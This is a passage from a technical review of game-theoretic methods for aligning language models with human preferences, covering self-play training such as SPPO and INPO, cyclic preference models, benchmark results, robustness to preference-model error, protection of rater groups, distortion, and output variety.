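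Extragradient methods instead reduce circling by taking a trial step before each update. The learner measures each response's win rate against the trial policy, then uses those win rates to update the original policy. In the worked example, a policy that mostly gives b would normally increase a, because a beats b. But c does better against the trial policy, in which a is more common, so the real update increases a by less. Each update needs two sets of comparisons, although optimistic methods avoid this by using the previous round's results as a forecast. These methods approach the penalised equilibrium if the game includes the penalty, and the original equilibrium otherwise. Zhou, Fazel and Du applied the idea to language models in 2025 as Extragradient Preference Optimization.

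### Turning the Hedge update into a loss

A language model can readily calculate the probability of a given response, but not Hedge's rescaling factor Z, because Z is a sum over all responses. The main training methods differ in how they avoid calculating Z.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replace it with a constant. Their method is SPPO, which they developed independently of SPO. Taking logarithms of the Hedge update without a penalty gives

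log(new(y)/current(y)) = η × w(y) − log Z

Any policy wins exactly half its comparisons with itself, so the average of w(y) over the current policy's responses is 1/2. For small steps, log Z is therefore close to η/2. SPPO trains the new policy to minimise the average of

[log(new(y)/current(y)) − η × (w(y) − 1/2)]²

In each round, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, and a preference model compares every pair of them to estimate w(y) for each response. With η = 1, a response that wins 80% of its comparisons becomes about 1.35 times as likely after training. The probability of a response that wins exactly half doesn't change.

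Wu and colleagues see SPPO as having an advantage over DPO. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the winning and losing responses, so training can widen the gap by making the losing response less likely without making the winning one more likely. SPPO instead gives each response its own target. However, the proof that SPPO converges covers only the average of all the policies and assumes that training finds the exact minimum in each round.

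INPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the penalty and avoids Z by comparing two responses. Dividing the update for y by the update for y′ cancels Z, so the new policy must satisfy h(y, y′) = η × (w(y) − w(y′)), where

h(y, y′) = log(new(y)/new(y′)) − ηλ × log(reference(y)/reference(y′)) − (1 − ηλ) × log(current(y)/current(y′))

This still contains two win rates, which would take many comparisons to estimate. INPO replaces them with the result of a single comparison between two responses from the current policy. It minimises the average of

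[h(winner, loser) − η/2]²

When raters prefer a to b 70% of the time, the target for h(a, b) is η/2 in 70% of comparisons and −η/2 in the other 30%. The average is 0.2η, which equals η × (w(a) − w(b)). With more responses, h can't match the average result of every pair, because h(y, y′) is the difference between one number for y and one for y′. The best fit gives each response a number that reflects its win rate against the current policy's other responses.

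The loss therefore uses only one number per response in each round and never has to represent a cycle. The cycle appears as changes in those numbers between rounds. A reward model refitted on the current policy's outputs ranks responses by the same win rate, so INPO is closely related to RLHF with frequent refitting.

The derivation assumes that labels are random, so a response preferred 70% of the time is labeled the winner 70% of the time. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, point out that most implementations always label the higher-scoring response as the winner. This turns the 70% preference into a 100% one, so the training target becomes the majority-only version of the Minimax Winner. Many implementations also generate several responses and keep only the best and worst, which violates the assumption that both are random samples from the current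 policy.

Rosset and colleagues' Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), from 2024, also compares pairs to cancel Z, but uses a likelihood-based loss instead of a squared one. Estimating the win rates it needs takes a lot of computation, so the version they ran uses the ordinary DPO loss on new responses in each round. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe it as an online version of DPO.

| Method | Policy covered by the theory | Target |
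|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average of all policies | Original game |
| DNO | Average of all policies | Original game |
| Nash-MD | Last policy | Penalised game |
| INPO | Last policy | Penalised game |
| MPO | Last policy | Original game |

### Preference models that can represent a cycle

All these methods need an automated judge for new responses, because human raters could not label each round quickly enough. If the judge is a reward model, its preferences have no cycles, so the Minimax Winner is the response with the highest score. Finding any other winner requires a model that judges the two responses together instead of scoring each one separately.

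The simplest design reads the prompt and both responses together and predicts the winner. SPPO used one such model, PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. Apart from handling cycles, these models may also be more accurate because they can compare details directly. Zhang and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 70% for Bradley-Terry reward models and say that preference models do clearly better.

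The drawback is the amount of computation. Comparing 64 responses with each other takes 2,016 readings, or 4,032 if the preference model reads each pair in both orders, while a reward model needs only 64. Order matters because preference models can favour a response for its position. Their predictions for the two orders may not add up to 100%, which breaks the antisymmetry that the game requires. Averaging the predictions from both orders restores antisymmetry.

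The General Preference Model (GPM) reads each response separately but represents it as a list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers per response, the comparison is

s(y, y′) = v₁ × v′₂ − v₂ × v′₁

where (v₁, v₂) represents y and (v′₁, v′₂) represents y′. The logistic function turns s into a probability. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the model is antisymmetric by construction. If we draw the representations as arrows of length 1, s is the sine of the angle from one arrow to the other. Three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each response beats the next about 70% of the time. The model reads 64 responses only 64 times, and the remaining comparisons are cheap arithmetic.

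Two numbers aren't enough when a fourth response beats all three. The other three arrows would have to lie within the same half-circle, but they are spread evenly around the whole circle. Huang and colleagues prove that GPM needs more than two numbers to represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. They also prove that for any fixed number, there are some cycles that GPM can't represent together with such a response.

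Their alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), adds an ordinary score to the comparison:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + cyclic part

The cyclic part is limited in size, so a response with a high enough score beats all the others, even if they form a cycle. Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial preferences. They used ratings from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response on several qualities, to construct cycles of three responses plus a fourth that beat them all. HRC and GPM both learned to identify the best response first and the cycle second, but HRC learned faster and ended with higher accuracy. A version of GPM with two numbers failed to learn the cycle.

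HRC's gains on ordinary data were small. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that asks a model to pick the best of four responses, HRC based on Gemma-2B-it scored 57.6%, against 56.4% for the best GPM and 55.9% for a Bradley-Terry reward model. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HRC scored 71.0% and the other two both scored 70.1%. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can represent cycles, because it only asks for the best response.

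HRC also doesn't fully separate its two parts. The theory requires the vectors in the cyclic part to average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore have learned some of the ordinary ranking. If so, the size of the cyclic part would be a poor measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

### Results on language models and image generators

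Most experiments use AlpacaEval 2.0. A judge, usually GPT-4 Turbo, compares the trained model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's own, and the score is the trained model's win rate, adjusted for length.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues used SPPO to train Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on 60,000 prompts, with PairRM as the preference model. Training raised the model's score by more than 11 points, to 28.5%. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they reached 38.8%. They also found that repeated rounds of DPO raised the model's PairRM score but tended to make it worse on other benchmarks, while SPPO's gains were more consistent.

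The following year, Zhang and colleagues compared several methods, all starting from the same version of LLaMA-3-8B, which had learned only from example answers. They ran INPO for three rounds, with new prompts in each. Arena-Hard uses harder prompts, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Method | Source of preferences | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.0% | 10.2% | 7.52 |
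| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% | 8.27 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

Iterative DPO repeats DPO on fresh responses from the current policy. SPPO beat it by about four points on AlpacaEval but not on the other two benchmarks. INPO with a preference model scored highest on all three.

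Wang and colleagues tested MPO on safety by training Gemma-2B for three rounds and having GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the starting model. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one round. After three, it won 79.5%, lost 9.6% and tied the rest. General ability changed little over four rounds of training with Llama-3-8B. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0, though the score on one of them, a test of multi-step reasoning, fell.

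Hu and colleagues adapted INPO to diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. They trained two versions of Stable Diffusion and measured how often five automatic scoring models scored the new images higher than the original model's. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between images, the newer version, SDXL, won 77.7% of comparisons on average, against 74.2% with online DPO. For the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 78.5% and 74.8%.

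Hu and colleagues had used the same five scoring models to choose the training images. The model generated eight images for each prompt, and the researchers kept the ones with the best and worst average rank. The higher win rates may partly reflect quirks of the scorers rather than what people like. Averaging ranks is the Borda rule with the five scorers as voters. If the scorers' majority preferences formed a cycle, averaging would remove it before training.

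In the update rule above, ηλ sets how much weight the reference policy gets compared with the current one. A weight of 1 gives a version of online DPO, and a weight of 0 gives self-play without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a weight of 0.5 did best on most measures. Its ImageReward score was 0.89, compared with 0.69 for a weight of 1. Hu and colleagues also found that INPO's squared loss did much worse than a logistic loss, which they attribute to the fixed labels described earlier.

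### What the gains come from

A language model can improve during self-play because it trains on fresh responses, and it may also benefit from a better loss or a more accurate preference model. Handling cyclic preferences may therefore account for only part of the gain, or none of it.

Zhang and colleagues also ran INPO with a reward model, whose preferences contain no cycles, and the results help separate these causes. On AlpacaEval, iterative DPO with the same reward model scored 12.3 points higher than the starting model. Replacing DPO with INPO added another 9.3 points, and replacing the reward model with a preference model added 5.0. So at least 21.6 of the 26.6 points came without cyclic preferences, and the other 5.0 may have come from more accurate preference judgments.

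Huang and colleagues provide similar evidence from Gemma-2-9B-it, with GPT-4o-mini as the AlpacaEval judge. The model scored 38.4% before training, 48.8% after SPPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model, and 52.2% after training with HRC. Self-play with the Bradley-Terry model, which cannot represent a cycle, therefore achieved about three quarters of the gain seen with HRC.

Even the last quarter is hard to attribute to cycles, because the training with HRC used Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization, which gives them less weight. This method starts with the ordinary scores and gradually introduces the cyclic part. In round n, it multiplies the score difference by 1 + 1/√n and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√n. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round, 29% of its full weight in the second and 42% in the third. In a separate comparison, a smaller language model trained with the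 gradual schedule scored 1.75 points higher on AlpacaEval than the same model trained with the full HRC model throughout.

Updating the opponent seems to matter. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma-2B won 79.5% of comparisons with the starting model after three rounds of self-play, but only 30.1% after training on the same number of prompts without self-play. They explain that a policy can overfit to a fixed opponent by learning to beat that opponent's particular responses. This supports using fresh comparisons, but doesn't show that the equilibrium is responsible for the improvement. The comparisons judged safety, which they chose because it is a single, well-defined quality, so there is little reason to expect cycles.

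The benchmarks could not show the main benefit of a Minimax Winner even if cycles were common. AlpacaEval compares every model with the same opponent, while the Minimax Winner protects against the strongest possible opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses paper would score higher against an opponent who always chooses rock than a player who mixes all three. A more relevant test would train new rivals to beat each finished policy and compare how often they succeed.

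Only the artificial tests, such as Huang and colleagues' constructed preferences and the earlier experiment with three colours, were certain to contain cycles. No result above shows that a language model served people better because its training took account of a cycle in their preferences. All the language models tested had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to the much larger models that leading developers release.

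### Choosing among samples without training

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) applies the rule when the model answers, without changing its parameters, so it also works for models available only through a company's interface. Its Best-of-Nash method samples N responses to a prompt, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and applies a linear program to the resulting table to find the Minimax Winner, a probability distribution over the responses. It then draws one response from that distribution. A faster version, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with a form of self-play that uses each round's results as a forecast for the next and returns the average of its rounds.

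In the tests, both methods used 64 samples from LLaMA3-SFT, a model with 8 billion parameters, and a preference model of the same size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared each answer with a reference answer from the dataset, in both orders. The table gives the win rate, counting each draw as half a win.

| Dataset | One sample | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
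| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

On TLDR, both methods roughly matched a version of the model trained with DPO. The evaluation used only 100 prompts per dataset, so a win rate could easily be off by four or five points, but the gains on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback are far larger. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the equilibrium, because picking the best of 64 samples with an ordinary reward model would probably also beat a single sample.

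Best-of-Nash avoids the problem of convergence because a table of 64 responses is small enough to solve exactly, but every answer requires 64 samples and 2,016 comparisons. The method also can't return a good response that the model never sampled, whereas training can make rare responses more common.

### When the preference model is wrong

Every method described here finds the winner of the game defined by the preference model, which may differ from the game defined by the raters' preferences. As shown earlier, a small error in every margin weakens the winner's guarantee only slightly. The larger risk is a preference model that is accurate on average but badly wrong about a few unusual responses.

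Hosseini and colleagues measure this risk. Let ε be the typical error in the preference model's predicted win rates (the root mean square) over pairs of responses from the base model. Let C be a measure of how poorly the base model covers the possible responses, which works out to 1 divided by the probability of the rarest one. With enough samples, no rival beats Best-of-Nash more often than

1/2 + 1.5 × ε × C

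With ten equally likely responses, C is 10. If the typical error is one percentage point, the limit is 65%, and guaranteeing that limit takes about 212 samples. With a hundred equally likely responses, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

C appears because ε is an average. If one response in a hundred accounts for all the errors, they can be large while the average stays small, and that response may wrongly become the winner. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this dependence on C. They construct two sets of true preferences that are equally compatible with the same preference model but have different winners, so any choice does badly on one of them. With ten responses and an average error of one point, some rival can win at least 51.8% of comparisons in the worse case. The comparable limit for reward models grows only with the square root of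 a similar measure, so poor coverage is more harmful when preferences can take any form.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, propose planning for such errors during training. They worry about "fragile consensus", where a policy settles on a response whose lead is too small to distinguish from noise. They train the policy to maximise its worst-case payoff when an adversary chooses both the rival and any preference function close enough to the estimated one.

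Uncertainty about the preferences is another reason to mix responses, even without a cycle. As a simplified example, suppose the preference model estimates that a beats b 51% of the time, but the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 54%. The ordinary Minimax Winner always gives a, which in the worst case wins only 48% of comparisons with b. A policy that gives a two thirds of the time and b one third of the time wins at least 48.7% against either response, wherever the true figure lies in that range.

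The gain here is less than one percentage point, because an error of a few points can do little damage. The approach should help more when the preference model could be badly wrong about some responses, but only if the set of plausible preference functions is wide enough to include the true one. The developer has to choose how wide to make the set, and if it is too wide, the policy performs worse because it guards against preferences that nobody has.

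The worst case is also hard to compute, because the best rival and the preference function depend on each other. Ahmed and colleagues therefore solve an easier game in which the adversary can choose any preference function but incurs a larger penalty for less plausible ones. They prove that the average policy approaches this game's solution at the usual rate of 1/√T and that, apart from a small technical adjustment, the game's value is never higher than the worst-case payoff in the original problem.

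In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, the robust policy had a better worst-case result than Nash-MD in every small game they tested, all of which had known preferences. On TL;DR, a summarisation task, outside language-model judges preferred it to Nash-MD in five of six set-ups. Ahmed and colleagues say the experiments illustrate the method but do not verify its guarantees. Testing the guarantees on a real chatbot would require knowing how far its preference model was from the raters' true preferences, including on responses the raters had never compared.

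## What winning half of all comparisons leaves out

A policy can win half of all comparisons and still serve many people badly. Suppose 51% of raters prefer answer a to answer b, and the other 49% prefer b. The Minimax Winner always gives a. If the same 51% are the majority on every question, the other 49% always get the answer they like less.

The rule has other gaps. Votes don't show how strongly each side holds its preference, a narrow majority can remove all variety from the output, and the guarantee assumes that the rival chooses without seeing the policy's answer.

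### Protecting groups of raters

Khalaf and colleagues, in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give an example with three chatbots and two groups of users. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3. English speakers also prefer model 1 to model 3, while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. Every preference has a margin of 0.6, so the favoured model wins 80% of the time.

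If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 overall, and the Minimax Winner always uses model 1. Spanish speakers then get a model that loses to model 3 in 80% of their comparisons. If the English share falls to 49%, the pooled votes form a cycle, and the Minimax Winner uses models 1 and 3 about half the time each.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a "robust lottery", which maximises the worst result over a range of possible group sizes:

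choose p to maximise: min over group sizes w, min over options b, of p's expected margin against b

The next table gives the solution to this example for any group sizes. The last two columns show the lowest win rate against any single model within each group.

| Rule | Models 1, 2, 3 | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax Winner, 51% English | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 20% |
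| Minimax Winner, 49% English | 49.5%, 1%, 49.5% | 35% | 35% |
| Robust lottery | 67%, 33%, 0% | 40% | 40% |

The robust lottery uses model 2 a third of the time, although both groups prefer model 1 to it. The lottery includes model 2 because it beats model 3 in both groups. Using model 2 protects Spanish speakers while hurting English speakers less than model 3 would.

A policy can protect a minority with little loss to the population as a whole. In the example with answers a and b, the robust lottery gives each answer half the time. This raises the lowest win rate for the 49% group from 0% to 25%, yet a policy that always gives a would beat the lottery in only 50.5% of all comparisons. The majority loses more, since its lowest win rate falls from 50% to 25%.

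A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets how far the group sizes can move from their shares in the data. At ρ = 0 the result is the ordinary Minimax Winner, and at ρ = 1 the population can consist entirely of one group. With ρ = 0.1, the mixture of a and b is already 55% to 45%.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on votes from LMArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts. They grouped 37,109 votes on 23 models by the language of the prompt: English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. English prompts accounted for 71% of the votes. The Minimax Winner was a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ρ = 1, the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

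On held-out votes, a larger ρ raised the win rate in the worst-served group and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. The same pattern appeared in HUMAINE, a dataset that records raters' ethnic groups. Robust lotteries also overfitted less. On LMArena, the gap between win rates on training and held-out votes fell from about six percentage points at ρ = 0 to about two at ρ = 1.

The evidence that language groups disagree about particular models is weaker. Khalaf and colleagues report that two randomly chosen groups would disagree 42% to 47% of the time about five pairs of models. But these are the most disputed of 253 pairs, and each received very few non-English votes. Gemini 2.0 Flash against Opus 4, for example, received 5 Chinese, 17 Polish and 10 Russian votes, so sampling error could easily reverse the majority in those groups.

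A robust lottery also requires someone to choose the groups. Dividing raters by language may hide a disagreement between age groups, and very small groups can give a few unusual raters a lot of influence. Khalaf and colleagues derive a value of ρ that allows for sampling error in the group sizes. With four groups and 37,109 votes, ρ is only about 0.02 at 95% confidence. A developer who chooses a much larger value is making a judgement about fairness, or expects the mix of users to change.

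### How much people care

A vote for a counts the same whether the rater slightly prefers a or cannot stand b. Researchers measure the resulting loss with a quantity called distortion. Suppose each rater has a reward between 0 and 1 for every answer, and a policy's welfare is its average reward over all raters. Distortion is then

welfare of the best policy / welfare of the chosen policy

in the worst case, over all sets of rewards that could have produced the observed votes. A distortion of 1 means that no welfare is lost, and a distortion of 5 means that the chosen policy may deliver only a fifth of what was possible.

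In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated the distortion of several training methods. They assume that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's score is that rater's reward multiplied by β. β is the same for everyone and measures how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher reward. For large β, the distortion of the Minimax Winner is at most about β/2. Halpern and colleagues explain that no rule can guarantee lower distortion if each rater contributes only one comparison.

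The upper limit follows from how votes respond to a gap d between two rewards. When the Minimax Winner's draw has the higher reward, its chance of winning exceeds 1/2 by at most βd/4. When the rival has the higher reward, the draw's chance falls below 1/2 by at least s × d, where

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)) − 1/2

Now let the rival be the answer with the highest average reward. Let G be the average gap in favour of the Minimax Winner's draw, counting zero whenever the rival is better, and let L be the average gap in favour of the rival, counted in the same way. The Minimax Winner wins at least half of these comparisons, so

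(β/4) × G ≥ s × L

If D = β/(4s), then L ≤ D × G. The rival's welfare is W + L − G, where W is the Minimax Winner's welfare, so it is at most W + (D − 1) × G. Rewards are never negative, so G cannot exceed W, and the rival's welfare is at most D × W. For large β, s is close to 1/2 and D is close to β/2.

| β | Chance of choosing the better answer when the gap is 0.1 | Limit on distortion, D |
|---|---|---|
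| 1 | 52% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.0 |
| 20 | 88% | 10.0 |

Losses close to the limit are possible. Suppose β = 10, and 69% of raters have a reward of 0.1 for a and 0 for b, while the other 31% have 0 for a and 1 for b. Raters choose a in 50.4% of comparisons, so the Minimax Winner always gives a, whose welfare is 0.069. The welfare of b is 0.31, which is 4.5 times as high.

The limit rises with β because raters' mistakes carry information about the size of a difference, and more reliable raters make fewer mistakes.

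Reward models do worse on this measure. According to Halpern and colleagues, RLHF without a KL penalty has a distortion of at least about β for large β when there are three or more answers, and the proven upper limit grows with β². With only two answers, RLHF and the Minimax Winner choose the same one. DPO fits the same scores as RLHF when nothing restricts them, so it should have the same distortion in this idealised setting.

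The gap widens when training includes a KL penalty. Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion is then exponentially worse than the Minimax Winner's, and has no upper limit if the compared pairs are not independent draws from one distribution. Halpern and colleagues report that the Minimax Winner keeps its guarantee for every reference policy and penalty strength, but only against policies that stay at least as close to the reference policy as it does. Gölz and colleagues point out a weakness in this kind of comparison, since a method that always returned the reference policy would have a perfect distortion of 1.

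These results compare worst cases, so they don't show that RLHF usually loses more welfare. They also depend on putting everyone's rewards on the same scale from 0 to 1 so that we can add up different people's satisfaction. Average reward is itself a debatable goal. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but many people would choose the first because it treats everyone equally.

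The best remedy is to collect more information from each rater. One comparison per rater is not enough to tell whether a population is indifferent between two answers or split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of rater. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can also reveal much more than pairwise choices, and the time a rater takes to answer partly indicates how strongly they feel.

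### Variety and the spread of opinion

The Minimax Winner mixes answers only when there is no Condorcet winner. Its output therefore may not reflect the spread of opinion, though people sometimes recommend it because it can produce varied answers.

We can't fix this by replacing the margin with another payoff. In a symmetric zero-sum game with two answers, the one with a positive payoff against the other gets all the probability, whatever the payoff's size, so a 60% majority can't produce a 60% probability. With a different payoff, the rule still chooses only from the Smith set as long as the payoffs are antisymmetric and majority winners get positive ones, because the earlier proof used only these two properties.

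A penalty for moving away from the reference policy makes matching possible in a special case. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) considers a game whose payoff is the log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)), with a penalty strength of 1. If the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model, the equilibrium is the policy that RLHF would produce from that model's scores. For example, if 60% of people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* and the reference policy gives each answer half the time, the equilibrium makes *a* 1.5 times as likely as *b*, so it gives *a* 60% of the time. But if the reference policy already gives *a* 90% of the time, the equilibrium gives it 93% of the time, because the result depends on the reference policy as well as on people's preferences.

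Matching opinion isn't always a good aim. If 30% of raters believe something false, few people would want a chatbot to repeat it in 30% of its answers. The case for variety is stronger in matters of taste, such as which joke or poem to offer.

### Letting users choose from several answers

Variety becomes more valuable when the model shows several answers and the user picks one. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a policy that generates k answers against a rival that generates one. The policy wins if the user likes one of its answers best.

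No policy can guarantee a win rate above k/(k + 1) in general. Suppose there are very many possible answers and every ranking of them is equally common among users. A rival that picks an answer at random will almost always pick one that is not among the policy's k answers. Each of the k + 1 answers is then equally likely to be the user's favourite, so the rival wins about one time in k + 1.

Drawing k answers from the Minimax Winner can fall far short of this. If 51% of users prefer a to b, all k answers will be a, so a rival that gives b wins 49% of the time however large k is. Cai and Zheng prove that, for every k, there are populations for which the win rate is arbitrarily close to one half.

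A game for k + 1 players achieves the best possible rate. Each player gives one answer, and a random user picks a favourite. In an equilibrium where all players use the same policy, each wins one time in k + 1, and no player can win more often by changing policy. So if we draw k answers from that policy, no single rival can beat all of them more than one time in k + 1.

The next table shows this for two answers when 60% of users prefer a. Players who give the same answer share the win equally. The last two columns show the lowest win rate against any single rival.

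| Answers shown | Probability of a in each draw | Policy from the larger game | Draws from the Minimax Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% | 60% |
| 3 | 68% | 75% | 60% |
| 9 | 60% | 90% | 60% |

With one answer, the larger game is the ordinary two-player game and the policy is the Minimax Winner. As the number of answers grows, the policy approaches the actual split of opinion. A policy that must please as many users as possible with several answers will therefore produce variety, so variety doesn't need to be a separate goal.

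The policy depends on how many answers the user will see. If a developer trains for two answers but shows only one, a policy that always gives answer a would win 52% of comparisons. Users also have to read all the answers, although Cai and Zheng suggest that a small model could predict each user's choice. Their guarantee is for the population as a whole, so an opinion held by a very small group may never appear unless k is large.

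### When the rival sees the answer first

The Minimax Winner comes from a game in which both players choose at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, a leader chooses first and a follower replies after seeing that choice. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) prove in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that a zero-sum Stackelberg game has an equilibrium for any payoff. They use the game to search for errors in preference models, but credit Pásztor and colleagues with applying the same structure to preferences in a method called Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback.

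The follower sees the actual answer, so the leader gains nothing from being unpredictable. If the payoff is the margin, the leader should choose the answer whose worst margin is least bad, which is the Simpson-Kramer rule from earlier. In the worked example, where raters prefer a to b 70% of the time and always prefer b to c and c to a, the leader gives b.

Each solution does badly in the game the other one solves. A rival who sees the answer first beats the Minimax Winner in 87.5% of comparisons and the leader's policy in 70%. But the leader's policy also loses 70% of comparisons to a rival who always gives *a* without seeing the answer.

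The simultaneous game fits a test in which two models answer independently, while the leader-follower game fits a user who reads one answer and asks for a better one. In the worked example, that user would see b and then a, and 70% of raters would consider the second answer better.

### Moving from one answer to the next

Koriyama and Liang also start from the idea of improving an existing answer, but without an opponent. They consider the simultaneous game too pessimistic, because it prepares the policy for the worst possible rival. Their method, Markov Chain from Human Feedback, repeatedly replaces the current answer x with a new answer y, chosen with probability

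Pr(x → y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(w(y, x) / λ)

where w(y, x) is the share of raters who prefer y to x. After many steps, the probability of each answer settles at a fixed value, whatever the starting answer. These final probabilities are the method's policy. Koriyama and Liang also allow a version based on log-odds, but it doesn't work for this example because a win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds.

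The table compares the three approaches on the worked example, with an even reference policy. For the Stackelberg leader, both players have the same penalty strength, λ, and the payoff is the win rate. Each entry gives the percentages of a, b and c.

| Penalty strength | Simultaneous game | Stackelberg leader | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 31, 37, 32 | 30, 37, 32 | 31, 37, 32 |
| λ = 0.1 | 34, 46, 19 | 5, 90, 5 | 32, 36, 32 |
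| λ = 0.01 | 41, 42, 17 | 0, 100, 0 | 33, 33, 33 |
| As λ approaches 0 | 42, 42, 17 | 0, 100, 0 | 33, 33, 33 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of game hardly matters. In a related result, Koriyama and Liang prove that the Markov chain and the simultaneous game nearly agree when the cyclic part of the payoff is small. They measure that part by subtracting the closest set of score differences from the payoffs and taking the largest remainder. In this example, that remainder is 0.4 when λ = 1, and the chain's distance from its final probabilities shrinks by at least 60% at each step. When λ = 0.1, the remainder is 4, and the theorem guarantees a reduction of only about 0.03% per step.

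With a weak penalty, the chain almost always moves to the answer that beats the current one by the most. It goes from a to c, from c to b and from b back to a, spending a third of its time on each. This matches the majority-only version of the Minimax Winner, because the chain's moves no longer depend on how much weaker a's win over b is than the other two wins.

The chain can also give a Condorcet winner almost no probability. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle in which every win is unanimous, and a fourth answer, d, beats each of them 51% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the simultaneous game returns d 27% of the time, the Stackelberg leader 93% and the chain only 1%. As the penalty weakens, the first two figures approach 100% and the chain's approaches zero. From a, the chain nearly always moves to c, because c beats a every time and d beats a only 51% of the time.

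The chain may do better when a user keeps asking for new answers. Koriyama and Liang consider three raters whose rankings form a cycle, like those at the start of the report. Each rater keeps sampling until their favourite appears. Independent draws from the Minimax Winner take three attempts on average, while moving each time to the answer that the majority prefers to the current one takes two. Picking answers at random without repeats also takes two attempts on average, so the gain in this example may come only from avoiding repeats.
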